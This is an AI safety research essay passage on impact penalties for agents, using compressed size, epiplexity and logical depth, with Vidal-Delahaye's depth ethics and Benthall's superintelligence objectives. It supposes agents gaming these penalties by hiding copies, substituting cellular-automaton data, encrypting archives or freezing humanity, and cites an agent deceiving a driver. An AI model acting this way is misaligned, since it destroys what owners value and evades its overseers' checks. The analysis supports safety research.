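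The theory requires two copies of a file to compress to almost the same size as one, but gzip doesn't achieve this for files longer than its window. Imperfect compression also pushed some distances above 1, which should be the maximum. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi add that nobody can calculate how far the result is from the ideal distance. A better compressor might even make the approximation worse, because it may not shrink all the sizes in the formula equally.

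Normalization suits the comparison of species but not a penalty. Erasing half of a notebook would score about the same as erasing half of a national library. The distance also shares the drawback of information distance that it is symmetric. A better starting point is a quantity that Cilibrasi and Vitanyi call conditional compressed information. Applied to the baseline and actual states, it gives

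d(s, b) = C(sb) − C(s)

which is the extra space needed to store the baseline state after the actual one. This is the practical form of K(b|s).

### A penalty on a smoothed grid

A small example, with numbers calculated directly rather than measured in an experiment, shows how these penalties would work. In a grid of 80 by 80 cells, most cells are black or white at random. The rest form a picture, away from the edges, made of solid squares that are each ten cells wide. The picture's four rows are BWBB, WWBW, BWWB and BBWB, where B is black and W is white.

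Smoothing divides the grid into 64 tiles of 10 by 10 cells that line up with the squares of the picture. A tile counts as white if fewer than 25 of its 100 cells are black, black if more than 75 are, and grey otherwise. A tile of noise has about 50 black cells, give or take five, so it is almost certain to be grey. The compressor reads the tiles row by row and writes one byte for each run of equal tiles. The picture has 12 runs and the grey around it has five, so the smoothed grid takes 17 bytes.

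The table compares the fall in compressed size with the bytes needed to rebuild the original smoothed grid from the new one. When rebuilding, the compressor may also copy any stretch of tiles from the new grid, and each copy takes three bytes.

| Change | New size, in bytes | Fall | Bytes to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random values for all the noise | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| Picture moved right by one tile | 17 | 0 | 4 |
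| Picture moved right by half a tile | 9 to 19 | 0 to 8 | 17 |
| Picture overwritten with noise | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Picture replaced by a checkerboard | 21 | 0 | 17 |

Both measures fall when the picture is lost, but not in response to the noise or a move by a whole tile. If the agent loses one point for each byte of the fall, it will not destroy the picture to gain ten points.

If the picture moves by half a tile, rebuilding the grid takes as many bytes as if the picture had gone, because no useful stretch of tiles still matches. Where a black square now covers half of a noisy tile, about 75 of the tile's 100 cells are black. This is the threshold, so chance determines the tile's shade, producing the same speckle as with the coffee cup. A designer could try all 100 ways of placing the tiles and use the lowest score, but this would take 100 times as much computing.

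The checkerboard is simpler than the picture, but a program that counts runs assigns it the largest size in the table. An agent penalized for reducing the compressed size could therefore destroy the picture and paint a checkerboard over it without penalty. If the program were gzip, the agent could burn one novel and print a second copy of another, because gzip compresses a duplicate outside its window as if it were new text. Measuring how much extra data is needed to rebuild what was destroyed prevents both tricks if the compressor's window is large enough. But the agent could still keep the score low by hiding a copy of the novel where the compressor would read it but the owner could not find it.

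### Running cost and the encrypted disk

Smoothing and compressing a small grid takes almost no time. Compressing a gigabyte at 50 megabytes a second takes 20 seconds, so an agent that compared 1,000 possible actions this way would need more than five hours for each decision. Compressors with large windows are usually slower. The agent could save time by compressing only the files that an action changes, but it would miss duplicates stored elsewhere. *The Algorithmic Regulator* mentions neural networks as better compressors, but they would take even longer.

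The table below compares K(b|s) with rough figures for C(sb) − C(s). We assume a coarse-graining that removes molecular motion, a window that covers the whole record, and a correction for the small added length from copying whatever has not changed.

| Change | K(b\|s), in bits | Compression estimate, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Burning the only copy of a book | About 2 million | 2 to 3 million |
| Burning one of a thousand copies | A few dozen | A few thousand at most |
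| Reshuffling a shuffled deck | About 226 | 300 to 400 |
| Moving furniture | About 330 | Several hundred |
| Warming the air by one degree | A few | A few dozen |
| Encrypting a disk and destroying the key | About 256 | Nearly the full compressed size of the files |

For the encrypted disk, the compression estimate approximates K(b|s) poorly, but it reflects the owner's loss much better than K(b|s) does. An ordinary compressor cannot find the short program that contains the key, and neither can the owner, so the files count as lost under the estimate.

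The same weakness produces false alarms. If an agent packs a folder into a zip archive and deletes the originals, the owner can restore everything in seconds. But the archive shares almost no passages with the original files, so the estimate again counts them as lost. The designer could have the program unpack every archive before comparing the two states, but the program would then need a list of every format people use to store data.

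## Epiplexity: structure that a learner with limited computing power can find

Measured with an ordinary compression program, an encrypted disk counts as lost, but only because the program lacks the computing power to find the key. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) include this kind of limit in their definition of structure. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the structural information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They proposed it in January 2026 as a guide to choosing training data for AI models, since structure that a model learns from one task may help it with others.

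### Two parts of a description

The observer's theory of the data is a program P that assigns a probability to every possible string. P must also be able to draw samples from this distribution, and it must do either job within T steps. For data X, the best program P* is the one that minimizes

|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

|P| is the program's length in bits. The second term is the average number of bits needed to pick out the actual data once P is known. At the minimum, the first part is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy:

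S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = average of log₂ 1/P*(X)

Suppose the data are 10 million characters of English, and there are only three candidate programs:

| Program's theory | Length, in bits | Remaining bits | Total | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All characters equally likely | 100 | 48 million | 48 million | 10⁸ |
| Letter frequencies | 1,000 | 41 million | 41 million | 10⁸ |
| Vocabulary and grammar | 2 million | 20 million | 22 million | 10¹² |

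An observer allowed 10¹³ steps would choose the third program, so the epiplexity is 2 million bits. With only 10¹⁰ steps, the third program is too slow and the epiplexity falls to 1,000 bits. Coin tosses and endless repetition both have low epiplexity at any reasonable limit, because a very short program describes each as well as possible.

Sophistication makes a similar split but sets no time limit. Adding one does not work, because Finzi and colleagues show that one short program could then serve as the theory of every string. This program runs whatever program it receives as input and stops when time is up. The input then holds all the information, and every string's sophistication becomes a small constant. Epiplexity avoids this by averaging over a range of possible data instead of judging a single string. A designer applying it to the state of a room or a disk must therefore treat that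 state as one draw from many possible states, or cut it into many pieces and treat those as the draws.

### Pseudorandom output counts as noise

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed of k bits into n bits that no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses, except with a tiny advantage ε. For an observer limited to feasible computation, Finzi and colleagues prove that

H_T > n − 2 − nε and S_T ≤ c + nε

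where c is a constant. If a generator stretches 256 bits into a million, the Shannon entropy of its output is at most 256 bits, but the time-bounded entropy is almost a million, and there is practically no structure to learn.

The proof relies on the fact that a program can give a probability of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᵗ⁾ or more to at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ strings, so a run of n real coin tosses is one of those strings with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ. If a fast program gave the generator's output such high probabilities much more often than that, checking those probabilities would distinguish the output from real coin tosses. The result assumes that secure generators exist, which depends on the unproved existence of one-way functions.

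### Structure from simple rules

Sophistication is low for nearly everything physical because it allows the theory "run the laws of physics", which no real observer could use. Finzi and colleagues conclude that natural data have high epiplexity for all practical purposes, even if a simple law produced them.

They explain this with Conway's Game of Life. An observer with enough computing power can predict the board many steps ahead by applying the rule over and over, which takes only a short program. A weaker observer has to learn which shapes stay still, which ones travel, and what happens when they collide. Describing all this takes a longer program, whose length grows with the size of the board. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a commentary on the measure, gives the example of all theorems that a proof checker accepts. A short program can list them by trying every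 string, but an observer without enough time to run it needs to learn some mathematics.

The proven results are much weaker than these examples suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some n-bit data grows at least as fast as log n, and log n is only about 20 for a million bits. The evidence for larger values comes from training neural networks.

### Loss curves, teachers and students

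Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks. The space needed to store a network's weights directly would greatly overstate how much the network has learned, so they describe the training that produced the network instead.

Their simpler method uses the training loss, the number of bits the network needs to encode each new item before learning from it. If Zᵢ is the item at step i, Pᵢ the network at that step and P_M the final network, the estimate is

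|P| ≈ Σᵢ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)]

This is the area between the loss curve and its final value. Suppose a network reads a million characters, and its loss is 5 bits per character for the first 100,000, 3 bits for the next 400,000 and 2 bits for the rest. The area is (5 − 2) × 100,000 + (3 − 2) × 400,000, or 700,000 bits. If the text is random letters, the loss never falls, so the area is zero. If the text is a single sentence repeated, the loss falls to almost nothing within the first few repetitions, so the area is small.

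This method is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper limit from another, as compression-based penalties do. The second method gives a real description of a network. A teacher network trains on the real data, while a student network proposes training examples of its own. At each step a short message records which proposal to accept, so that the accepted examples follow the teacher's distribution. Anyone with the messages can repeat the student's training without the teacher. Their total length is approximately

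|P| ≈ Σᵢ KL(teacherᵢ ‖ studentᵢ)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's output with the student's predictions. The messages cost almost nothing when the two networks agree.

Loss-curve estimates are usually several times larger than teacher-student estimates, but the two methods rank similar datasets in roughly the same order. Finzi and colleagues found the teacher-student method 2 to 10 times slower. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it needs about 2.3 times the arithmetic of ordinary training.

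With either method, the researchers try networks of different sizes and keep the one that gives the shortest total description for a given amount of computing. That amount includes training, so unlike time-limited effective complexity, these estimates count the computing needed to find a theory as well as to run it.

### Structure against noise in experiments

The clearest test used cellular automata whose cells are each 0 or 1. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates, given its starting state, and measured the information in 100 million cells of output. They compared three rules whose programs are almost identical:

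| Rule | Behaviour | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Does not fall | High | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex, with moving patterns | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

The chaotic rule scores as low as the periodic one, as a measure of structure requires.

Finzi and colleagues also give the example of animal pictures with their pixels shuffled at random, which would have high entropy and almost nothing to learn, but they report no measurement of it. Qiu and colleagues measured a similar contrast by training a network on 5 billion tokens (the units a network reads) of each kind of data, in a single pass. They found little learnable structure in random strings and repeating strings, much more in images, and the most in text.

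Finzi and colleagues compared natural data from web text, chess games and small greyscale images, using 5 billion tokens of each and networks of up to 160 million parameters. The images held the most total information but the least epiplexity, and over 99% of their information was random. Text had the most epiplexity, though it was still a tiny fraction of the text's total information. To estimate epiplexity for larger datasets, they derive a formula from published results on how loss falls with more data. Assuming unlimited computing power, the formula gives about 90 billion bits for a trillion tokens of text and 5 billion for a trillion tokens of raw 32-by-32-pixel images.

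Later work supports epiplexity's original purpose. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five kinds of text. Networks trained on text with higher epiplexity did better on unrelated tasks, with a correlation of 0.88, though this is based on only five data points. However, data can be useful for training without being valuable to an owner. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, whatever its content.

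### A penalty on lost structure

A designer could penalize the fall in epiplexity from the baseline state to the actual state:

d(s, b) = max(S_T(b) − S_T(s), 0)

Finzi and colleagues did not propose or test this use, so its effects have to be inferred from their definition and results.

The inference works best for the encrypted disk. Before encryption, a learner can find much structure in the files. Afterwards, the disk looks like coin tosses to the learner and its epiplexity is almost zero, so the agent is penalised for nearly all the structure it has hidden. Logical depth, unrestricted effective complexity and K(b|s) all fail to capture this loss.

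The result depends on treating the key as random. For one fixed key, the definition still allows a short, fast program that contains the key. Averaging over all possible keys rules this out, because no short program works for every key. The problem hardly arises in an actual estimate, since training will not find a 256-bit key.

As with K(x), extra copies of a book add almost nothing to epiplexity, so burning a duplicate hardly lowers it. Distinct texts do add to it, but by less and less as the collection grows. According to the formula for large text collections, destroying half of a collection would lower its epiplexity by about 39%.

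Losing a single unique record hardly changes epiplexity. In a parish register, a learner can find the layout of the entries and the common surnames, but who was born on which day counts as time-bounded entropy. An agent could therefore replace the register with invented entries in the same style and incur no penalty. It could do the same to family photographs, because so much of the information in images counts as random.

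Epiplexity also makes the substitution problem worse. Unlike logical depth, it can grow quickly, as when rule 54 creates it with a tiny program and 48 updates. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no general law limiting the increase to roughly the length of the generating program. An agent could therefore burn a library and restore the score by filling a disk with cellular automata.

Partial destruction can even raise epiplexity. In one experiment, researchers gave networks a table of probabilities and a sequence of 512 symbols generated from it. Epiplexity was higher when they hid some of the table's eight columns than when they hid none or all of them, because the networks had to learn both to read the table and to infer what was missing. The order of the data also affects epiplexity. The same chess games had higher epiplexity when the final position came before the moves than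 when it came after.

Conditional epiplexity offers a way round substitution. Finzi and colleagues define S_T(Y|X) and H_T(Y|X) by giving the program X as input when it predicts Y. A designer could use the sum

d(s, b) = S_T(b|s) + H_T(b|s)

which is a time-limited version of K(b|s). New cellular automata would not lower this penalty, because they do not help anyone reconstruct the library. If the key is random, the encrypted disk scores nearly the full compressed size of the files. A zip archive scores very little, because a short program can unpack it quickly, whereas compression software counted it as a loss. But the sum includes entropy, so it protects the parish register only by protecting every record of coin tosses equally.

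### Whose computing power?

Both penalties depend on T, and the agent and its overseers may have very different computers. Suppose a laboratory keeps recordings in which only a very large network can find a pattern. If T matches the overseers' computers, the recordings count as noise, and a penalty for lost epiplexity does not discourage the agent from overwriting them. If T matches the agent's computers, the penalty protects structure that the overseers cannot check. With that T, an agent that could break the cipher would also measure no loss on the encrypted disk, although the owner still could not open a file.

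Choosing the largest possible T does not solve this. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the state of rule 54 after 64 updates, either directly or by writing out 16 states along the way. As computing power increased, the direct predictors at first found more structure. Past a threshold, the step-by-step method worked better and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because the network had learned to apply the simple rule itself. The researchers expect such drops to be uncommon in natural data at realistic levels of computing power.

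Epiplexity depends on the observer's knowledge as much as on its speed. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that the epiplexity of a simulator's output can collapse once the observer has the simulator's code. Similarly, an observer who already knows English has much less structure left to learn from one more novel. The first penalty might therefore be almost zero if a well-read agent burned the last copy of that novel.

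### The price of an estimate

Estimating epiplexity takes a lot of computation. The comparison of text, chess and images allowed 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per description. A processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 17 hours for each description, so comparing 1,000 possible actions would take almost two years. Smaller networks would be faster but would find less structure. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither estimation method naturally gives a low-compute signal for each batch of data.

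Qiu and colleagues explain that the teacher-student estimate only grows during training, even when the network forgets something. The agent therefore could not save time by continuing to train one network as the world changes, and would need a new training run for each state.

Estimating epiplexity also requires far more data than most objects contain. A book has about a million characters, while the experiments on natural data used about five billion tokens. A deck of cards has only one order to learn from. Finzi and colleagues say that errors from the choice of network and training settings rarely change the ranking of very different datasets. But an impact penalty would be calculated by comparing two nearly identical states, such as a library with and without one book, and small errors could exceed the true difference.

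An agent might also learn to exploit those errors. Su and colleagues trained one network to write text that would raise another's epiplexity. When they replaced their usual reward with one based only on the latest batch, the text drifted towards noise. Its perplexity under a standard language model, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, was 170, compared with 58 for text written with the usual reward and 25 for real text. Even the usual reward is a proxy for epiplexity, and they have no proof that maximizing it maximizes epiplexity.

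### Verdicts on the six changes

The entries in the table hold when the coarse-graining removes molecular motion, the observer cannot break the cipher, and the key is random. The middle column covers the whole library in the two book cases, only the disk in the encryption case, and the altered object in the other cases. The last column gives the time-limited description of the baseline state when the actual state is known.

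| Change | Fall in epiplexity | Description of b given s, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Burning the only copy of a book | Small | 2 million or more |
| Burning one of a thousand copies | Almost none | A few dozen |
| Reshuffling a shuffled deck | None | About 226 |
| Moving furniture | Almost none | About 330 |
| Warming the air by one degree | Almost none | A few |
| Encrypting a disk and destroying the key | Nearly all of it | Nearly the full compressed size of the files |

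The fall in epiplexity counts the damage to the disk and none of the three harmless changes, but it penalizes the loss of a book's last copy little more than the loss of a duplicate. The conditional description scores both kinds of damage far above the other four changes without needing a list of goals or protected objects. Like K(b|s), it still counts every reshuffled deck.

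## Proposals to protect logical depth, and whether complexity tracks value

A deviation measure that detects every loss of structure could still be a poor guide to damage, because people may not value the structure that is lost. Two proposals assume that deep structure is valuable. One makes logical depth the basis of ethics, and the other builds it into the goal of an extremely powerful machine.

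### Logical depth as an intrinsic value

In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye look for an ethics that any agent could adopt, whether a person, a robot or an extraterrestrial. They want it to explain values that human societies share, such as the condemnation of murder and theft, and to apply where human-centred ethics has no answer, as with the destruction of a newly found planet full of life. They reject energy as a measure of complexity, since an aluminium ingot takes a great deal of energy to produce and no energy flows through a painting. They choose logical depth instead, on the principle that the harder an object would be to rebuild, the more value it has.

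Three duties follow: to preserve deep structure, to augment it, and to "recursively promote" whatever preserves and augments it. The third duty covers things that have little depth themselves. A composer who writes a new piece adds depth directly. Recording the piece makes it less likely to disappear, founding a library protects many recordings, and supporting a government that funds libraries protects them more indirectly. Vidal and Delahaye likewise value a library's alarm system and the Earth's climate because both help preserve deep structure.

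Many accepted values fit this scheme. Killing a person destroys a unique product of genes, learning and experience, and extinction destroys structure that nobody could recover. The scheme fits other values badly, such as equality, because if applied strictly it would rank a genius above an average person. Vidal and Delahaye avoid this by giving everyone equal rights, which they think works better for society as a whole.

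One of their examples shows how loosely depth is tied to usefulness. They count the blockchain, the public record behind Bitcoin, as very deep. Each recent block contains the answer to a puzzle that takes computers roughly 10²³ guesses to solve. A program that outputs the record can save about 76 bits per block by leaving out the answer and repeating the guesses to find it, so every near-shortest program is extremely slow. The record would be just as deep if the currency had collapsed and nobody wanted it.

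### Copies, distribution and deletion

Vidal and Delahaye consider destroying one of 100 copies of a book less serious than destroying the last one, because duplicates add almost nothing to depth. They say a copy's value also depends on how one totals depth across the world. They divide the universe into parts, such as people, countries or planets, and list five possible goals.

Suppose one town has a library with a depth of 10 units, and a second town has no library, which counts as 0. A donor can either give the second town a copy of the library or pay for new work that raises the first library's depth to 12.

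| What the donor maximizes | Result of copying | Result of new work |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of both towns taken together | 10 | 12 |
| Sum of the towns' depths | 20 | 12 |
| Depth of the shallower town | 10 | 0 |
| Depth of the deeper town | 10 | 12 |
| Product of the towns' depths | 100 | 0 |

Vidal and Delahaye do not choose between these goals. They point out that an ethics based on happiness must also choose between total happiness, average happiness and the happiness of the worst off. For a deviation measure, the choice determines which fires count as damage. If the second town's copy burns, the depth of the two towns together stays at 10, but the sum of their separate depths falls from 20 to 10. A designer who adds up the depths of a thousand households would penalize burning one household's copy of a book as heavily as burning the only copy in existence.

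Vidal and Delahaye also allow deleting redundant copies, although keeping a few may speed up later work. They allow deleting data that is easy to reconstruct too, because it takes up space. In the nineteenth century, for example, mathematicians published large tables of prime numbers, and destroying one would have been a real loss. Computers now generate primes so quickly that storing such tables is wasteful.

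This advice is sensible, but logical depth doesn't explain it. The depth of a table depends on the fastest near-shortest program that could produce it, whether or not anyone has discovered that program. A table of primes was just as deep in 1850 as it is today, and only the available machines and known algorithms have changed. Vidal and Delahaye similarly argue that losing Galileo's telescope design would matter little because modern telescopes do the same job better. That judgement depends on what people use telescopes for, which is not part of a telescope's depth.

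### Benthall's two formulas

*Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* (Benthall, 2014) discusses what goal to give a "supercontroller", a hypothetical machine that is arbitrarily good at achieving its goal. Such a machine would destroy humanity if its goal were to make as many paperclips as possible. Benthall wanted a formula that, as the machine's goal, would lead it to preserve human history and let it continue.

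Let u be a description of the universe at some future time, and h a description of humanity when the machine starts, including its DNA, brains, culture and records. D(u) is the logical depth of the universe, and D(u/h) is its depth relative to humanity, meaning the computing time still needed when h is supplied free. Benthall first proposed that the machine maximize

D(u/h) / D(u)

Benthall intended the numerator to favour computation that starts from humanity, and the denominator to discourage deep computation that ignores it, such as overwriting people's brains with a fast program for solving logic puzzles. A commenter, Manfred, imagined people enslaved as the moving parts of a giant computer. Benthall replied that the results of such a computer would not depend on humanity in particular, and that the formula should instead favour a world in which everyone makes ever more elaborate art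 about the human condition.

The formula does the reverse. If human history continues, h contains much of the work needed to compute u, so D(u/h) is lower than D(u) and the ratio is below 1. If the machine wipes out every trace of humanity, h doesn't help compute u, so D(u/h) equals D(u) and the ratio is 1.

In Manfred's second example, which exposed the problem, a spy named Alice wants to send home a deep message that looks shallow to her enemy Bob. She encrypts it with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message. Bob sees only shallow noise, but anyone with the key can recover the deep message. A supercontroller could use the random details in human records as its pad and hide long, pointless calculations in what looks like noise. D(u) would then be tiny and D(u/h) large, so the ratio could be enormous.

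Benthall replied that Manfred's key is random and shallow, whereas h is deep, and that knowing a random string can't change how long something takes to compute. That is wrong in general. Bennett's pair of random-looking strings, each deep relative to the other, is a counterexample, and h contains plenty of random detail, such as the accidents of human genetics. But while working through the example Benthall agreed that something was seriously wrong with the formula. Minimizing D(u/h) alone would not do either, because a flattened, featureless globe would score well. Benthall settled on maximizing

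D(u) − D(u/h)

which is the amount of computing that knowledge of humanity saves. The table compares the two formulas, assuming that humanity has a depth of 10 at the start.

| Future | D(u) | D(u/h) | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human history continues | 100 | 90 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Self-copying machines replace humanity | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| The globe is flat and featureless | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
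| Noise hides deep calculations, with human records as the key | 1 | 50 | 50 | −49 |

Benthall defends the new formula in *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* by comparing futures like the first two at moments when both universes are equally deep. The quickest way to compute the first is to continue from where human history left off. In the second, the machines have overwritten everything humanity produced, so starting from h saves no computation.

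### Hashing, freezing and the choice of h

One commenter predicted that a machine with the second formula would apply a hash function to h repeatedly and fill the universe with the results. A hash function quickly turns data of any size into a short, random-looking string. The results would be easy to compute from h but would preserve nothing that anyone cares about. Benthall replied that a universe filled with copies of one hash would have only limited depth, and asked for a proper argument. Another commenter answered that the machine would keep computing new hashes instead of copying one.

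Taken literally, the prediction fails because the first hash is only about 256 bits long. A short program can contain those bits and compute all the later hashes from them as quickly as a program that starts from h. Knowing h saves almost no time, so the score is close to zero.

Encryption shows that the worry behind the prediction is still sound. Suppose the machine encrypts h with a fixed key and deletes everything else. Anyone who has h can produce the encrypted version quickly, so D(u/h) is close to zero. The slow growth law implies that the encrypted version is almost as deep as h, so D(u) is about 10. The score is therefore about 10, the same as for the continuation of human history.

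No future can score much higher than D(h), the depth humanity already had when the machine started. One way to compute the universe is to compute h first and then compute u from h, so D(u) is at most about D(h) + D(u/h). Benthall states this inequality in rough form in the first discussion. The score, D(u) − D(u/h), is therefore at most about D(h). A sealed archive of humanity reaches this limit even if no humans remain alive.

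A commenter made a similar point by imagining a machine that puts people in stasis pods and then superheats the moon. Benthall answered that heat adds entropy but not depth, but conceded that the machine could freeze humanity and then grow fractal "grey goo", a mass of self-copying machines. Benthall estimated D(u/h) for that future at about D(u) − D(h), which gives the maximum score.

Other critics objected that the formula is unnecessary once someone has written h, a full description of humanity, because the machine could simply be told to keep h in existence. Benthall replied that h doesn't have to identify what is essential about people, since it can include everything that might matter and the valuable parts can be found later. The critics answered that a machine could be told to preserve that larger collection directly too, whereas a machine using the formula might concentrate on parts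 of h that nobody values. One of them added that nobody could be sure h contained everything important unless it also contained everything unimportant. Benthall hoped that people could correct omissions if machines became powerful slowly. The critic doubted it, because there would be no better version of h to check against.

### Depth as a penalty instead of a goal

Many of these objections concern what a machine would build to get a higher score. One commenter on the first formula imagined that people might produce the most depth when they are in pain, in which case the machine would create many people and torture them. A reader similarly objected to *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, an essay predicting that a superintelligence would spare humanity as a source of new patterns to learn. The reader asked how likely it was that a happy, flourishing society would be the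 best possible arrangement of molecules for producing novelty.

These objections are much weaker if the penalty applies only to a fall in depth. The agent then gains nothing by adding depth, so it has no reason to torture people or grow grey goo. The exception is the substitution problem, in which an agent that has destroyed something creates new depth to cancel the penalty.

The objection about h is also weaker here. A penalty compares the actual state with the baseline state, which already includes people, so nobody has to write a description of humanity. The designer still has to choose a coarse-graining and decide how much of the world to measure. The commenter who imagined the torture also complained that the first formula could not rank a future in which someone stubs a toe below one in which nobody does. This is a serious fault in a machine's only goal, but it matters less in a penalty,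 because the task reward can guide choices between outcomes that the penalty scores equally.

An agent that encrypts a country's archives or puts its population into stasis still hardly lowers the logical depth of anything. It has no reason to do either for its own sake, but a penalty on lost depth will not stop it if either is convenient for its task.

### Are valuable things complex?

The case for penalizing any loss of complexity has a simple form:

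1. Valuable things are complex.
2. Complex things are valuable.
3. So a loss of complexity is damage.

The conclusion depends only on the second premise, but a designer also needs the first to be true so that damage shows up as a loss of complexity. The penalty misses real damage if the first premise is false and produces false alarms if the second is.

Clean water is a counterexample to the first premise. Once coarse-graining has removed the motion of the molecules, a reservoir can be described briefly by its shape, its temperature and a list of dissolved minerals. If an agent lets poison leak into it, that adds one item to the list. Neither logical depth nor effective complexity falls. K(b|s), the information needed to recover the old state from the new one, is only about 50 bits, because a program only has to set the poison's concentration back to zero.

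An empty runway is valuable because nothing is on it. Suppose an agent leaves 1,000 crates on a runway 3 kilometres long and 60 metres wide. Recording each crate's position to the nearest centimetre and its angle to the nearest degree takes about 40 bits, so the description grows by about 40,000 bits. A program can recover the baseline state just by deleting every crate, so K(b|s) is again a few dozen bits. An attainable-utility measure would easily detect the loss if one of its goals were to land an aircraft.

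Vidal and Delahaye could answer that water and runways fall under their third duty because they support complex things. This answer works well for the reservoir, since the poison would eventually kill people and animals, and an agent that forecast those deaths would find a large loss. But the agent would then have to predict the effects on everything that depends on the water instead of making a simple measurement, and Vidal and Delahaye admit that indirect effects make value harder to assess. The answer works less well for the runway. If flights land elsewhere and passengers arrive three hours late, people have lost something they care about, but nothing complex has disappeared.

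A plain white canvas may have little structure of its own, but Vidal and Delahaye suggest that the complexity of minimalist art may lie in the new relations it creates between the work and the world. If such relations count, almost anything that people value can be called complex, and the first premise excludes almost nothing.

### Are complex things valuable?

The smallpox virus evolved over a long time. Its genome has about 186,000 letters, or 372,000 bits at two bits per letter. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and since the mid-1980s the only official stocks have been in two laboratories. Vidal and Delahaye's ethics gives special weight to endangered species, and the virus is among the rarest organisms.

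A depth penalty would not have prevented the vaccination campaign, because depth hardly changes while any copy survives. The penalty would apply when someone destroyed the last samples. K(b|s) would be lower, since laboratories have published the genome and a program could copy most of the information from their records. Some scientists want to keep the samples for research on vaccines and treatments, not because the virus is complex.

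A tumour also contains information that exists nowhere else. Each mutation takes about 33 bits to record, 32 for its place in a genome of three billion letters and one or two for the new letter. A tumour with 10,000 mutations therefore holds about 330,000 bits, two thirds as much as the parish register of 10,000 births. Destroying the tumour could incur two thirds of the penalty for burning the register, even though it would help the patient.

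Malware can score even higher. A one-megabyte program that compresses to half its size holds about 4 million bits, twice as much as the novel in the earlier examples. Copies elsewhere would reduce K(b|s) to a few dozen bits. But some malware encrypts each copy with a different key to avoid detection. Ordinary compression software can't find the similarities between these copies, so an estimate based on it would count each deleted copy as a unique loss.

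Vidal and Delahaye also ask whether their ethics requires respect for a murderer, who is as complex as anyone else. They answer that one has to consider society as well as the individual, because a murderer has destroyed deep structure and may destroy more. The same reasoning justifies removing a dangerous tumour, since it threatens a much more complex patient, but it gives no reason to remove a harmless growth that the patient finds ugly.

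They also reply to the objection that people often prefer simple things. Someone may enjoy an airport novel more than a Nobel laureate's work, they argue, but still choose to save the laureate's if one of the two had to disappear forever. This is plausible, but both works are novels. A better test of whether complexity itself matters would be a choice between the last copy of an airport novel and the last copy of an equally long piece of ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay.

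The correlation between complexity and value depends on the place. In a library or a workshop, most complex objects are there because somebody wanted them, as Amodei and colleagues assume when they argue that disruptions are bad on average. But in an infected computer or patient, the complex object may be what is causing the harm.

### Can a measure of impact ignore values?

These counterexamples are part of a wider dispute about whether any measure of impact can be useful without information about what people want. Arbital gives the example of an AI that has to paint all cars pink. Finishing the task will cause owners to notice the new colour, which is acceptable. If the paint consists of self-replicating machines, finishing the task may also lead to the machines eating bystanders. The boundary between acceptable and bad consequences of the task depends on values.

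Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, nevertheless gives a reason for hope. Nobody can easily define the impact on everything people care about, but a simpler quantity, the impact on everything, might always be at least as large:

impact on what people value ≤ impact on everything

An agent that keeps the right-hand side small then also keeps the left-hand side small, without knowing what people value. Yudkowsky adds that aliens with very different minds could probably devise a measure that humans would also regard as safe. The difficulty is keeping the right-hand side from being large for every action, since every action disturbs countless particles.

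Measures of complexity were supposed to avoid such false alarms, but they do not provide an upper bound on harm, because poisoning the reservoir does great harm with almost no loss of complexity. For Yudkowsky's purpose, this failure is worse than counting the smallpox virus as valuable, since a bound can be too high and still be safe.

Krakovna, who helped to develop relative reachability, is more doubtful. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), she said that a measure that is both useful and independent of values is probably impossible, and credited the point to Rohin Shah. She discussed an example from Armstrong in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The loss matters only if the bucket held special water that the owner needs. Krakovna does not think a measure has to be free of values. Designers could put preferences into the way they represent states, or into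 the weights on different options. A separate penalty might still make the agent's reward easier for people to interpret.

*Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* argues against purely formal definitions with a joke about a "low-impact" AI that has only four possible outputs. Three turn on coloured lights, and the fourth either turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war; its designers can't remember which. Having so few outputs obviously does not make the AI safe.

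*World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2019) argues that people judge impact by how much something changes their ability to achieve what they want, not by how much it changes the world. In the discussion, Kaj Sotala gives the example of a pile of money on the Moon. Moving it to Alpha Centauri changes its position enormously but has almost no impact, because nobody could spend it in either place.

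This account explains why the runway matters and the exact arrangement of dust does not. A reader, riceissa, objected that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to apply the account, and that with such an understanding it might not need a separate impact measure. Matthew Barnett replied that a penalty tolerates more error than a goal. A powerful agent pursuing a slightly wrong goal may cause a catastrophe, but one that preserves people's ability to achieve slightly wrong goals will probably also preserve their ability to achieve the right ones. TurnTrout answered that the theory describes what people find impactful and is not a design for an agent. An agent that tried directly to keep people's expectations high might deceive them, for example by distracting a driver who is about to notice a cliff.

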